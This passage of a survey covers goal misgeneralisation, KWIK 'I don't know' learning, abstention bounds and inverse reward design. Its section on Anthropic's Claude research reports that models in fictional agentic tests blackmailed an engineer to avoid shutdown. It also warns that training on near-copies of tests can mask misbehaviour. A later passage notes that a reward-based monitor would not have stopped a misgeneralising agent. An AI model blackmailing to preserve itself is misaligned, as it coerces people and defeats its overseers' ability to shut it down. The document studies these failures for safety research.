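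The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. That assumption is reasonable for cheese in a maze, where a line of code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. When the reward comes from a model trained on human feedback, the adversary may find situations that people never rated. Designers can then use those situations to see where feedback is missing, but someone still has to supply it.

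### Predicting the goal from the training history

Designers would benefit from knowing in advance which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. To measure preferences, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 rounds for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

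The agents' choices between such pairs were mostly consistent, even though training had not determined how they should choose. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three quarters of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. This measures how coherent the preferences were, and requires first seeing the agent choose in the new mazes.

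Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours, whereas colour had mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The two experiments used different networks and images, so a designer cannot assume that either feature will always have more influence.

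The agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each colour and shape a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose the level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already has a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each feature, bringing "cross" to 1.5 and "black" to 0.5. "Red" keeps its value of 1. The agent would therefore still prefer a red cross, at 2.5, to the black cross it was trained on most recently, at 2.

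In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model identified the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.71 percent of clear cases. This fell to 79.03 percent when they left out rounds in which the agent reached neither object.

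Both percentages come from the data used to fit the model. On training histories withheld from fitting, its average error was 0.153, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast. That is almost the same as the 0.151 on the fitted data and well below the 0.368 from giving every outcome equal probability. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also did much better than chance on agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages still got 87.10 percent right, so order mattered less than the individual examples might suggest.

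This is good evidence that the learned goals follow a pattern. But all the agents used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and the researchers trained each only once. They also knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features. A designer in a less artificial setting may not know which features are relevant.

### A language model trained mostly on chat

Anthropic found a comparable gap in the training of its Claude language models. It had tested models in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks on their own. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

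Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer report on this work. The feedback might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They conclude that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the feedback meant to make Claude 4 models safe came from ordinary chat, without tools. It had worked well for chat but did not carry over to agents.

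They argue that where the safety training gave too little guidance, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. They report that misbehaviour was more common in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the rewards were causing it. This evidence is indirect, but the remedies also support the explanation. In one experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

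The feedback may have failed to change the model's earlier tendency in situations that the feedback did not cover. That would make the model more like Brown and Young's agents, which kept their first goals after training on a second, than like the CoinRun agent, which learned a wrong goal from its feedback.

The researchers also tried training the model on scenarios much like the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1 percent.

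A much less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in ordinary chat, did as well with about 1/28 of the data. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without much improving behaviour elsewhere, which makes the remaining problem harder to detect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after such training, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

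Anthropic says every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. However, its researchers later found concerning behaviour when they explored a wider range of simulated deployments. The perfect scores are real progress, but they apply to scenarios the developers already knew about.

### Signs of inexperience

In the game experiments, the agents acted competently and gave no outward sign of doubt, partly because of how the researchers built them. The CoinRun agent could move and jump but could not ask questions, so its behaviour could not have shown whether anything in its network detected the coin's unfamiliar position. Later experiments added a way for agents to ask.

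The CoinRun agent's critic continued to predict high reward near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the prediction. A monitor designed to stop the agent when expected reward was low would therefore not have stopped it. The sphere-visiting agent did not change its behaviour even when it received penalties. Brown and Young's agents had fairly stable preferences among objects on which they had received no feedback, so consistent behaviour does not prove that an agent has enough evidence.

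A system trained to ask for missing information can still learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher asked the right questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but when it had none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking at least one question.

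### Whether more varied training is enough

Many of these results suggest that the agents needed broader training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels largely fixed the problem, and in Shah and colleagues' version it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. Training with longer rounds fixed the shield-collecting agent. Anthropic got a small but significant improvement by adding descriptions of tools to chat training, even though the model never needed to use the tools. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes language models that learned to reject true statements. Either removing examples of rejecting false statements or adding examples of accepting true ones reduced the problem.

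But the original CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels. They varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, so the agent became skilful but its goal was not corrected. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, just as more honest patients would not have helped the care robot. Designers may not know which feature they need to vary. *Chunky Post-Training* notes that developers assemble training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the combined data.

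Some features stay constant in training because they are constant in the world at the time. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would both have fitted nearly all her requests. After the pandemic began, the assistant might keep booking restaurants even if it had information that she now preferred video calls. Its designers could have included a pandemic in training, but they could also have included a war, a water shortage and many other changes, most of which would never happen.

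We cannot tell from these experiments how often such omissions cause harm. Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of the examples to produce failure. They suggest taking features that were fixed in training, changing them one at a time, and measuring what fraction of the changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

Varied training is still useful, and it may be the simplest remedy for any difference that designers can anticipate and rate correctly. For the differences they miss, the system would need to consider more than one possible goal and detect when those goals would lead to different actions.

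## Answering "I don't know" when hypotheses disagree

The agents in the game experiments had no way to signal that their training had left a question open. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is a formal framework that includes such a signal. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined it for tasks in which a learner predicts an output, such as a cost or a yes-or-no label, for each input. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is the true rule. If its evidence determines the output, it predicts that output. Otherwise it returns ⊥, meaning "I don't know".

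Before a run, the learner receives the set of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment picks the true rule from H without revealing it. Each round then has four steps:

1. The environment chooses an input, and may choose the least helpful one.
2. The learner returns a prediction or ⊥.
3. If it predicts, the prediction must be within ε of the true output. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
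4. If it returns ⊥, it observes the true output or a noisy version of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of ⊥ answers must also stay within a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink and the problem gets larger. Without this limit, a learner could meet the accuracy requirement by always answering ⊥.

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that new inputs come from the training distribution. KWIK makes no such assumption, which is why Taylor and colleagues considered it for inductive ambiguity identification. They took it as a precedent for guaranteeing that a system eventually makes no significant mistakes.

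### Eliminating hypotheses

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm, which needs noise-free observations and a finite set of hypotheses. The learner keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every output observed so far. If all the hypotheses in the version space make the same prediction for a new input, the learner returns that prediction. If they disagree, it returns ⊥, observes the true output and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

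This learner never makes a mistake. The true rule fits every observation, so the learner never deletes it, and any unanimous prediction must match the true rule's prediction. The learner returns ⊥ only when the hypotheses give at least two different outputs. At most one of these outputs is correct, so the learner then deletes at least one hypothesis. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the true one, so the learner can return ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

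Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there without another patron, the peacemaker. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner returns ⊥ at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group could return ⊥ 1,024 times.

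With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. If Ann and Bob come in without Cal, the pairs give different predictions, so the learner returns ⊥. If a fight then breaks out, Cal must be the peacemaker, and two pairs remain. If all three come the next evening, both pairs predict peace, so the learner can predict peace without knowing whether Ann or Bob is the instigator.

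The limit of |H| − 1 is sometimes the best possible. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off with 1,024 possible values. A learner that chose its own questions could find the cut-off in ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. A KWIK learner cannot choose its inputs, and Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum note in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that for such rules each answer may eliminate only one hypothesis. The learner could then return ⊥ 1,023 times.

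### A route with an unknown cost

A learner can't enumerate infinitely many hypotheses, but it can sometimes use algebra instead. In another example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels across a map by one of three routes. Each edge of the map has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with true weights [1, 2, 0]. The agent can see every edge's features but doesn't know the weights, and it observes an edge's cost only by crossing it.

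Every route includes four edges with features [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The routes differ in their other edges:

| Route | Other edges | True cost | Cost under guessed weights [1, 1, 1] | Cost that follows from the first trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | Unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The agent first takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A standard regression method might choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations. The middle route then has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it on every later trip. Each trip costs exactly what the agent predicted, so it never discovers that the top route costs less.

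A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from its observations. The three weights sum to 3 and the first weight is 1, so the other two sum to 2. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] must therefore cost 2, however the two weights divide that sum. An edge with features [0, 0, 0] costs nothing under any weights. The bottom route must cost 12 + 2 + 0 = 14. (The paper also once gives this cost as 15, which does not match its own vectors.)

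The top route depends only on the third weight, which could take any value as long as the second weight compensates. The learner therefore returns ⊥ for [0, 0, 1]. The home-care robot could have used the same method to detect that its ratings from honest patients did not determine its two weights.

In general, the learner can calculate an edge's cost exactly if the edge's feature vector is a linear combination of feature vectors it has already observed. Each time it returns ⊥, it adds a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With d features there can be at most d such vectors, so the learner returns ⊥ at most d times, even though there are infinitely many possible weights.

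Noise makes a KWIK learner return ⊥ many more times. The learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses just to estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads. Getting within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 185 tosses, and the learner returns ⊥ before each one. For linear functions with noisy observations, the limit rises from d to Õ(d³/ε⁴), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, doubling the number of features multiplies the limit by 8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16.

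### Exploring and holding back

After the first trip, Li and colleagues' agent provisionally assumes that the unknown edges are free. The top route then appears to cost 12, so the agent tries it, observes the missing cost and finds the best route. On each trip, the agent either takes an optimal route or learns about a new independent vector, so it takes a worse route at most three times.

KWIK grew out of this kind of exploration. An earlier algorithm, Rmax, tracks which parts of the environment it has measured accurately and encourages the agent to visit the rest. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes the general method of using a KWIK learner for exploration, which is to raise the apparent value of the areas where the learner returns ⊥.

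This is the wrong response when a decision is critical. If the unknown edges cross a frozen river, a cautious agent should assume that their costs are high. If each could cost as much as 10, the top route might cost 32, so the agent keeps to the middle route. It stays safe, but every trip costs one point more than necessary, and the agent never learns this.

Asking someone who knows the river avoids both problems. The limit on ⊥ answers still holds, so the agent would need to ask at most three questions. But the KWIK protocol assumes that an observation follows every ⊥. In exploration the agent gets that observation by acting, whereas in a critical decision a person has to supply it before the agent acts.

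### The price of never guessing

Some rules, such as conjunctions, are easy to learn if the learner can make a few mistakes, but extremely hard to learn without making any. A conjunction is true only when all of certain conditions hold, as in "the machine is safe to start if the guard is closed and the pressure is low". The learner sees whether each of n conditions holds but doesn't know which ones matter.

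A learner that may make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure. Each mistake gives it a case where the rule was true, which shows that any condition missing from that case is unnecessary. Li and colleagues note that n + 1 mistakes are enough when there are n possible conditions. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) ⊥ answers, because a "false" case shows only that some required condition was missing. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need roughly a million ⊥ answers.

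But the only mistake that guessing "false" can cause here is refusing to start a safe machine. If such refusals do little harm and someone corrects them, the learner can avoid both the questions and the accidents. KWIK forbids all mistakes equally, so it cannot make use of a harmless default.

Sometimes there is no such default. Sayedi and colleagues consider rules that are true for exactly one setting of n switches. With 20 switches, there are 1,048,576 settings. A learner that always predicts "false" makes one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to return ⊥ 1,048,575 times. But if the setting that makes the rule true causes an explosion, even one mistake is unacceptable.

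Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces how often the learner must answer "I don't know" (⊥). With one mistake allowed, Sayedi and colleagues have the learner count how many hypotheses in the version space predict each label. If the minority has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, the learner predicts with the majority. Otherwise it returns ⊥. Each ⊥ before the first mistake eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| of them. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can finish with at most √|H| more ⊥ answers. The total is at most 2√|H|, or about √(2|H|) with a more carefully chosen threshold. With k mistakes allowed, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

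| Mistakes allowed | Limit on ⊥ answers with a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the hypotheses.

The problem resembles a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. A second egg lets you skip floors, because you can still find the answer after breaking the first. When a mistake would be catastrophic, none can be allowed, so the system can't take this kind of shortcut. The counting rule also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. With a million hypotheses and one mistake allowed, a system following the rule would take an action that is deadly under 900 of them, because 900 is below the threshold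 of 1,000.

A learner can take the stakes into account by assigning a penalty to each outcome. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which the learner sees every label, the penalty for a mistake is infinite, and the penalty for abstaining is finite.

Sayedi and colleagues also give an efficient method for rules like "sound the alarm if any of certain sensors is on". If the known sensors do not determine the answer and exactly one sensor of unknown relevance is on, the learner returns ⊥, since the correct answer will show whether that sensor matters. If two or more unknown sensors are on, it predicts an alarm, and a mistake shows that all of them are irrelevant. With 20 sensors, it makes at most 10 mistakes, and each mistake reduces the limit on ⊥ answers by two. All its mistakes are false alarms, so it suits cases where only a missed alarm would be catastrophic.

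### When the true rule is missing

All the accuracy guarantees so far depend on realisability, the assumption that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. Li and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with an example of two learners. One assumes that the output is the input's distance from an unknown point, and the other assumes that the output lies on a straight line. Both observe an output of 2 for input 2, and 4 for input 8. Only one rule of each kind fits these observations, so the first learner concludes that the point is 4, and the second that the line has slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3.

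For input 1, the first learner predicts 3 and the second, which considers only straight lines, predicts 5/3. Each learner alone would give its prediction with certainty. Li and colleagues run both with an algorithm that returns ⊥ ("I don't know") when they disagree. The true output is 3, so the algorithm discards the straight-line learner. If the designer had considered only straight lines, the system would have predicted 5/3 instead of returning ⊥.

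It would also have had no chance to correct itself, because in the KWIK protocol the learner observes an output only after answering ⊥, and a learner with one remaining hypothesis never answers ⊥ again. The definition limits the number of ⊥ answers even when the true rule is missing from the hypotheses, although the predictions need not then be accurate. A learner can therefore stop asking questions because all its remaining hypotheses share the same error. The enumeration algorithm can detect that its hypotheses are inadequate only if an observation contradicts every one of them.

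Wrong answers from people are dangerous for a similar reason. If a person mislabels one case, the enumeration algorithm deletes the true rule. Algorithms for noisy observations avoid this by deleting a hypothesis only after it has made enough errors, which requires more questions.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the realisability assumption by allowing even the best hypothesis to be somewhat inaccurate. They proved that an efficient learner of this kind gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that learning could be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even when all the hypotheses are linear.

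In the route example, suppose the true costs can differ from the best weighted sum by up to half a point per edge. The agent predicted a cost of 2 for [0, 1, 1] by subtracting one observed cost from another. Each observed cost may be off by half a point, and the new edge's cost may be too, so the prediction could be wrong by 1.5. Longer calculations can accumulate more error, and d independent observations no longer determine every other cost.

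Jessica Taylor proposed a different relaxation, the grain-of-truth condition, in the MIRI talk. The learner has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to each possible rule f for labelling inputs. Q is wrong in some way, and the learner does not know the true prior P. The condition requires that, for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

If k is 100, the learner gives every rule at least a hundredth of its true probability. Equivalently, Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1/k, and some other distribution. The learner does not have to know which part of the mixture is correct.

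This lets the learner bound a risk without knowing P. Summing the inequality over all the rules under which a fixed strategy would cause a catastrophe shows that the true probability of catastrophe is at most k times the learner's estimate. If k is 100 and the learner estimates the risk at one in a million, the true risk is at most one in 10,000. The estimate has to cover the whole strategy in advance, including how the learner will respond to what it observes, because after particular observations the true and estimated probabilities may differ by more than a factor of k.

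The condition is still an assumption about what the learner can represent. If P gives some probability to a rule and Q gives it none, no value of k satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, a very large k satisfies it but makes the bound useless, and designers have no obvious way to measure k. Taylor reported only that initial results suggested good performance without catastrophic behaviour in some cases, such as supervised learning on a stream of examples.

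Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, proved a KWIK guarantee using a mixture of this kind. Their learner starts with K equally weighted models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation. If one of them is true, the mixture satisfies the same inequality with k equal to K. The learner drops a model from its plausible set once the probability that model gave to the data falls below δ times the probability the mixture gave. A single surprising observation need not eliminate the true model, and the probability of ever eliminating it is at most δ. The learner predicts only if every plausible model's forecast is within a common threshold of the mixture's.

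With K models, the number of ⊥ answers is at most on the order of (K/ε) ln(K/δ), where ε limits the squared distance between predictions. This is manageable for 100 models, but a neural network has far too many possible weight settings to list as separate models. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few features.

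### Unfamiliar inputs among ordinary ones

KWIK is demanding partly because it allows every input to be the worst possible one. Montasser (2026) notes in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* that, under that condition, a learner that may abstain cannot learn even intervals on a line. A more recent model by Surbhi Goel and colleagues assumes that ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution but lets an adversary insert any others. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but abstaining counts only on ordinary inputs. In the basic version, the learner sees the correct label after every round.

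How well a learner can do depends greatly on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method for a learner that knows it. The number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension of the hypotheses, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For cut-offs on a line, the VC dimension is 1. In a million rounds with cut-offs, the method would make at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstain on at most two ordinary inputs.

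Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that when the learner does not know the distribution, its mistakes and unnecessary abstentions can total at least on the order of √T over T rounds, even when the VC dimension is 1. In their hard case, the learner has to identify the nodes on a hidden path through a tree. The rounds form about √T blocks, and only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs. If the learner abstains, there is about a 1 in √T chance that the input is ordinary and the abstention unnecessary. If it predicts that a node is off the path, it has a similar chance of being wrong until it has seen the right node for that block. Either choice adds on the order of 1/√T expected errors per round, so the expected total is on the order of √T. For a million rounds, this is on the order of 1,000 errors.

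Designers can choose whether to reduce mistakes or unnecessary abstentions. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its unnecessary abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α), where d is the VC dimension and 0 ≤ α < 1. They also prove that, in general, no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. A system that must keep its mistakes below a small fixed number, however long it runs, may therefore have to abstain on a constant share of ordinary inputs.

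These results do not transfer directly to a system that learns by asking, because it gets a label when it abstains but may get none when it predicts. Blanchard and colleagues also study the opposite arrangement, in which the learner sees labels only after it predicts.

Both of these papers assume that some hypothesis labels every input correctly. Montasser instead allows arbitrary labels. His method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules with one below a hypothesis and one above it. It predicts where the two rules agree and abstains where they differ. For suitable classes of hypotheses, including linear classifiers and some neural networks, it can keep both unnecessary abstentions and excess mistakes to about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class.

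"Excess" mistakes are those beyond what the best available hypothesis would make. If every hypothesis ignores whether a patient is well, the best one may make many mistakes, and Montasser's guarantee allows the learner to make them too.

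## Inferring a range of possible rewards and asking about the differences

A KWIK learner returns "I don't know" whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree, whether a wrong answer would cause a scratch or an explosion. An agent that assigns a probability to each possible reward function can also weigh how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Inverse reward design infers those probabilities from a reward function that a person wrote. People usually write such a function with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as evidence about what its designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

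In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to cross open ground to a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot meets lava, it may drive straight in if it follows her reward function literally, because Alice never chose a penalty for lava. But a heavy lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour on the ground she had in mind, so the robot should allow for the possibility that she wanted one.

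Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An omission is informative only if the speaker had a reason to mention what was left out. Alice had no reason to mention lava, so her silence doesn't mean she is indifferent to it.

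### From a written reward to a range of rewards

The method describes each path by its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and the reward for a path is a weighted sum of them. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w* the weights she really wants. A robot that follows w̃ in the training environment takes paths with some average features φ̃. The observation model assumes that Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, by her true standards:

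P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

The number β says how good Alice is at choosing weights. At zero, she picks at random. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible set of true weights w after the robot has seen what Alice wrote:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before seeing Alice's function. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the method from favouring weights just because they make every path look good.

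Suppose Alice's function leads the robot across eight squares of dirt and two of grass. The weighted sum w·φ̃ is then

8 × w(dirt) + 2 × w(grass) + 0 × w(lava)

The lava weight drops out, including from every term in Z(w), because no path in the training environment crosses lava. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot ends up as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, although it has learned something about dirt and grass.

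Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One adds up a random sample of functions instead of all of them. The other has the robot infer Alice's reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour her function produces.

### The Lavaland experiment

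"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The paper compares robots that used inverse reward design with one that took the written reward literally, by the share of test runs in which each robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In one, the lava feature was always zero in training. In the other, two sensors always agreed in training, but the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. As with the home-care robot, the two features could not be separated using the training data. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot.

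In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and had no separate feature for lava. The designer wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. The results were similar to those of the simple versions. Many formulas give the same rewards to dirt, grass and targets but different rewards to lava, and the cautious robot avoided squares where the rewards differed between formulas.

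In the last version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design also faced a harder inference, because its planning now used terrain that the classifier had already sorted. Adding such a classifier may therefore hide the difference that should make the robot cautious.

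These are small simulated worlds with linear rewards. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what Alice wants.

### Crossing, going round or asking

Inferring a range of possible rewards isn't enough to make a robot careful. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and going round it reduces the reward by 2. The table also includes a robot that can ask what lava is worth without a penalty.

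| Choice | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Go round | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ask, then choose | −2 | 0 | +10 | 2.67 | −2 |

Without the option to ask, a planner that uses the average reward crosses the lava. It would do the same if it were certain that lava was worth 0, so working out the uncertainty hasn't helped it. A worst-case planner goes around the lava. In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case planner that took the lowest reward among a sample from the posterior.

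The same caution also makes the planner avoid unfamiliar good things. If lava is worth +10, the worst-case planner gives up 12 points, and averaged over the three possibilities it gives up 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. This loss is acceptable if −10 stands for the destruction of the robot, but not if it stands for muddy wheels.

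Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If we subtract 20 from both options in the case where lava is worth +10, crossing is worth −10 and going round −22. Crossing is still better by 12, so Alice's preferences have not changed. But the worst case for going round is now −22, against −10 for crossing, so the planner chooses to cross the lava. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured each reward relative to a baseline. Using the average features of the robot's training behaviour as the baseline worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

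The last row of the table shows a further problem. Asking raises the average result from 0 to 2.67, so a planner that maximises the average would accept a penalty of up to 2.67 for asking. A strict worst-case planner never asks if there is any penalty, because its worst result is −2 whether it asks or goes round. One solution is to use the worst case to decide how to act without an answer, and the average to decide whether to ask.

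### Choosing what to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using the posterior well. But a system with many uncertain weights needs a way to decide which questions to ask first. Soares imagines a learner that starts by asking about wind patterns and elevation, and whose programmers lose interest long before it asks about brains.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) chooses questions by how much information the answers are expected to give. In its example, Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer from her reward function that the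 $7 flight is best, but not what she thinks of overnight flights.

The active version therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, so her final reward function could not have shown which of the two she prefers. She chooses the function that selects the $8 flight, and the system can infer that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight.

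To select a query, the system calculates its expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

The second term removes questions whose answers are unpredictable but carry no information about the reward. Suppose the system expects "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If the answer depends only on the true reward, the question provides one bit of information. If Alice has no view and would answer at random, both terms equal one bit, so the question provides no information.

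Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and a grid world with 20 hot and cold objects. After each of 20 queries, they measured the regret of the resulting policy in new environments. Actively chosen queries did substantially better than random ones and than ordinary inverse reward design. In a separate test, even random queries with few options did better than the ordinary method after as few as five answers. Queries with many options were more informative at first, but those with few options became better once the system had mostly found the best behaviour and needed to compare worse alternatives.

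The system also worked when the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features, although the queries used only simple weighted sums. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident and performed badly, so its falling uncertainty would have been a misleading sign that it had asked enough.

The method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. No query about flights could reveal Alice's view of lava, for example, because none of the flights involves it. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by continuing to query the person after deployment. The agent groups several environments it has encountered into a batch and selects the one query expected to give the most information across them. The person answers that query separately for each environment,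 and the updated probabilities become the starting point for the next batch.

In a 12 × 12 grid world, an agent that asked questions about a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 answers, but never completely identified the reward function. With batches, the agent identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. When each new batch introduced features that had been zero before, the agent needed about 40 answers. Its reward function already included these features, so the experiment does not show that the agent could discover a feature its designer had left out.

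The agent also plans cautiously until its questions are answered. Liampas's best-performing planner subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. While the agent was very uncertain, this almost halved the variance of its results, but the agent also earned much less reward. In the lava example, the variance is 66.7, so crossing scores −66.7. The planner would go round even if that gave a reward of −60, although crossing could never give less than −10. Liampas warns that a large enough variance penalty could make an agent choose a certain harm over an uncertain benefit.

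A program that knew the true reward answered the queries in both studies, with some random error. Real people would find the comparisons harder, and neither study shows how much harder.

### Questions that matter to people

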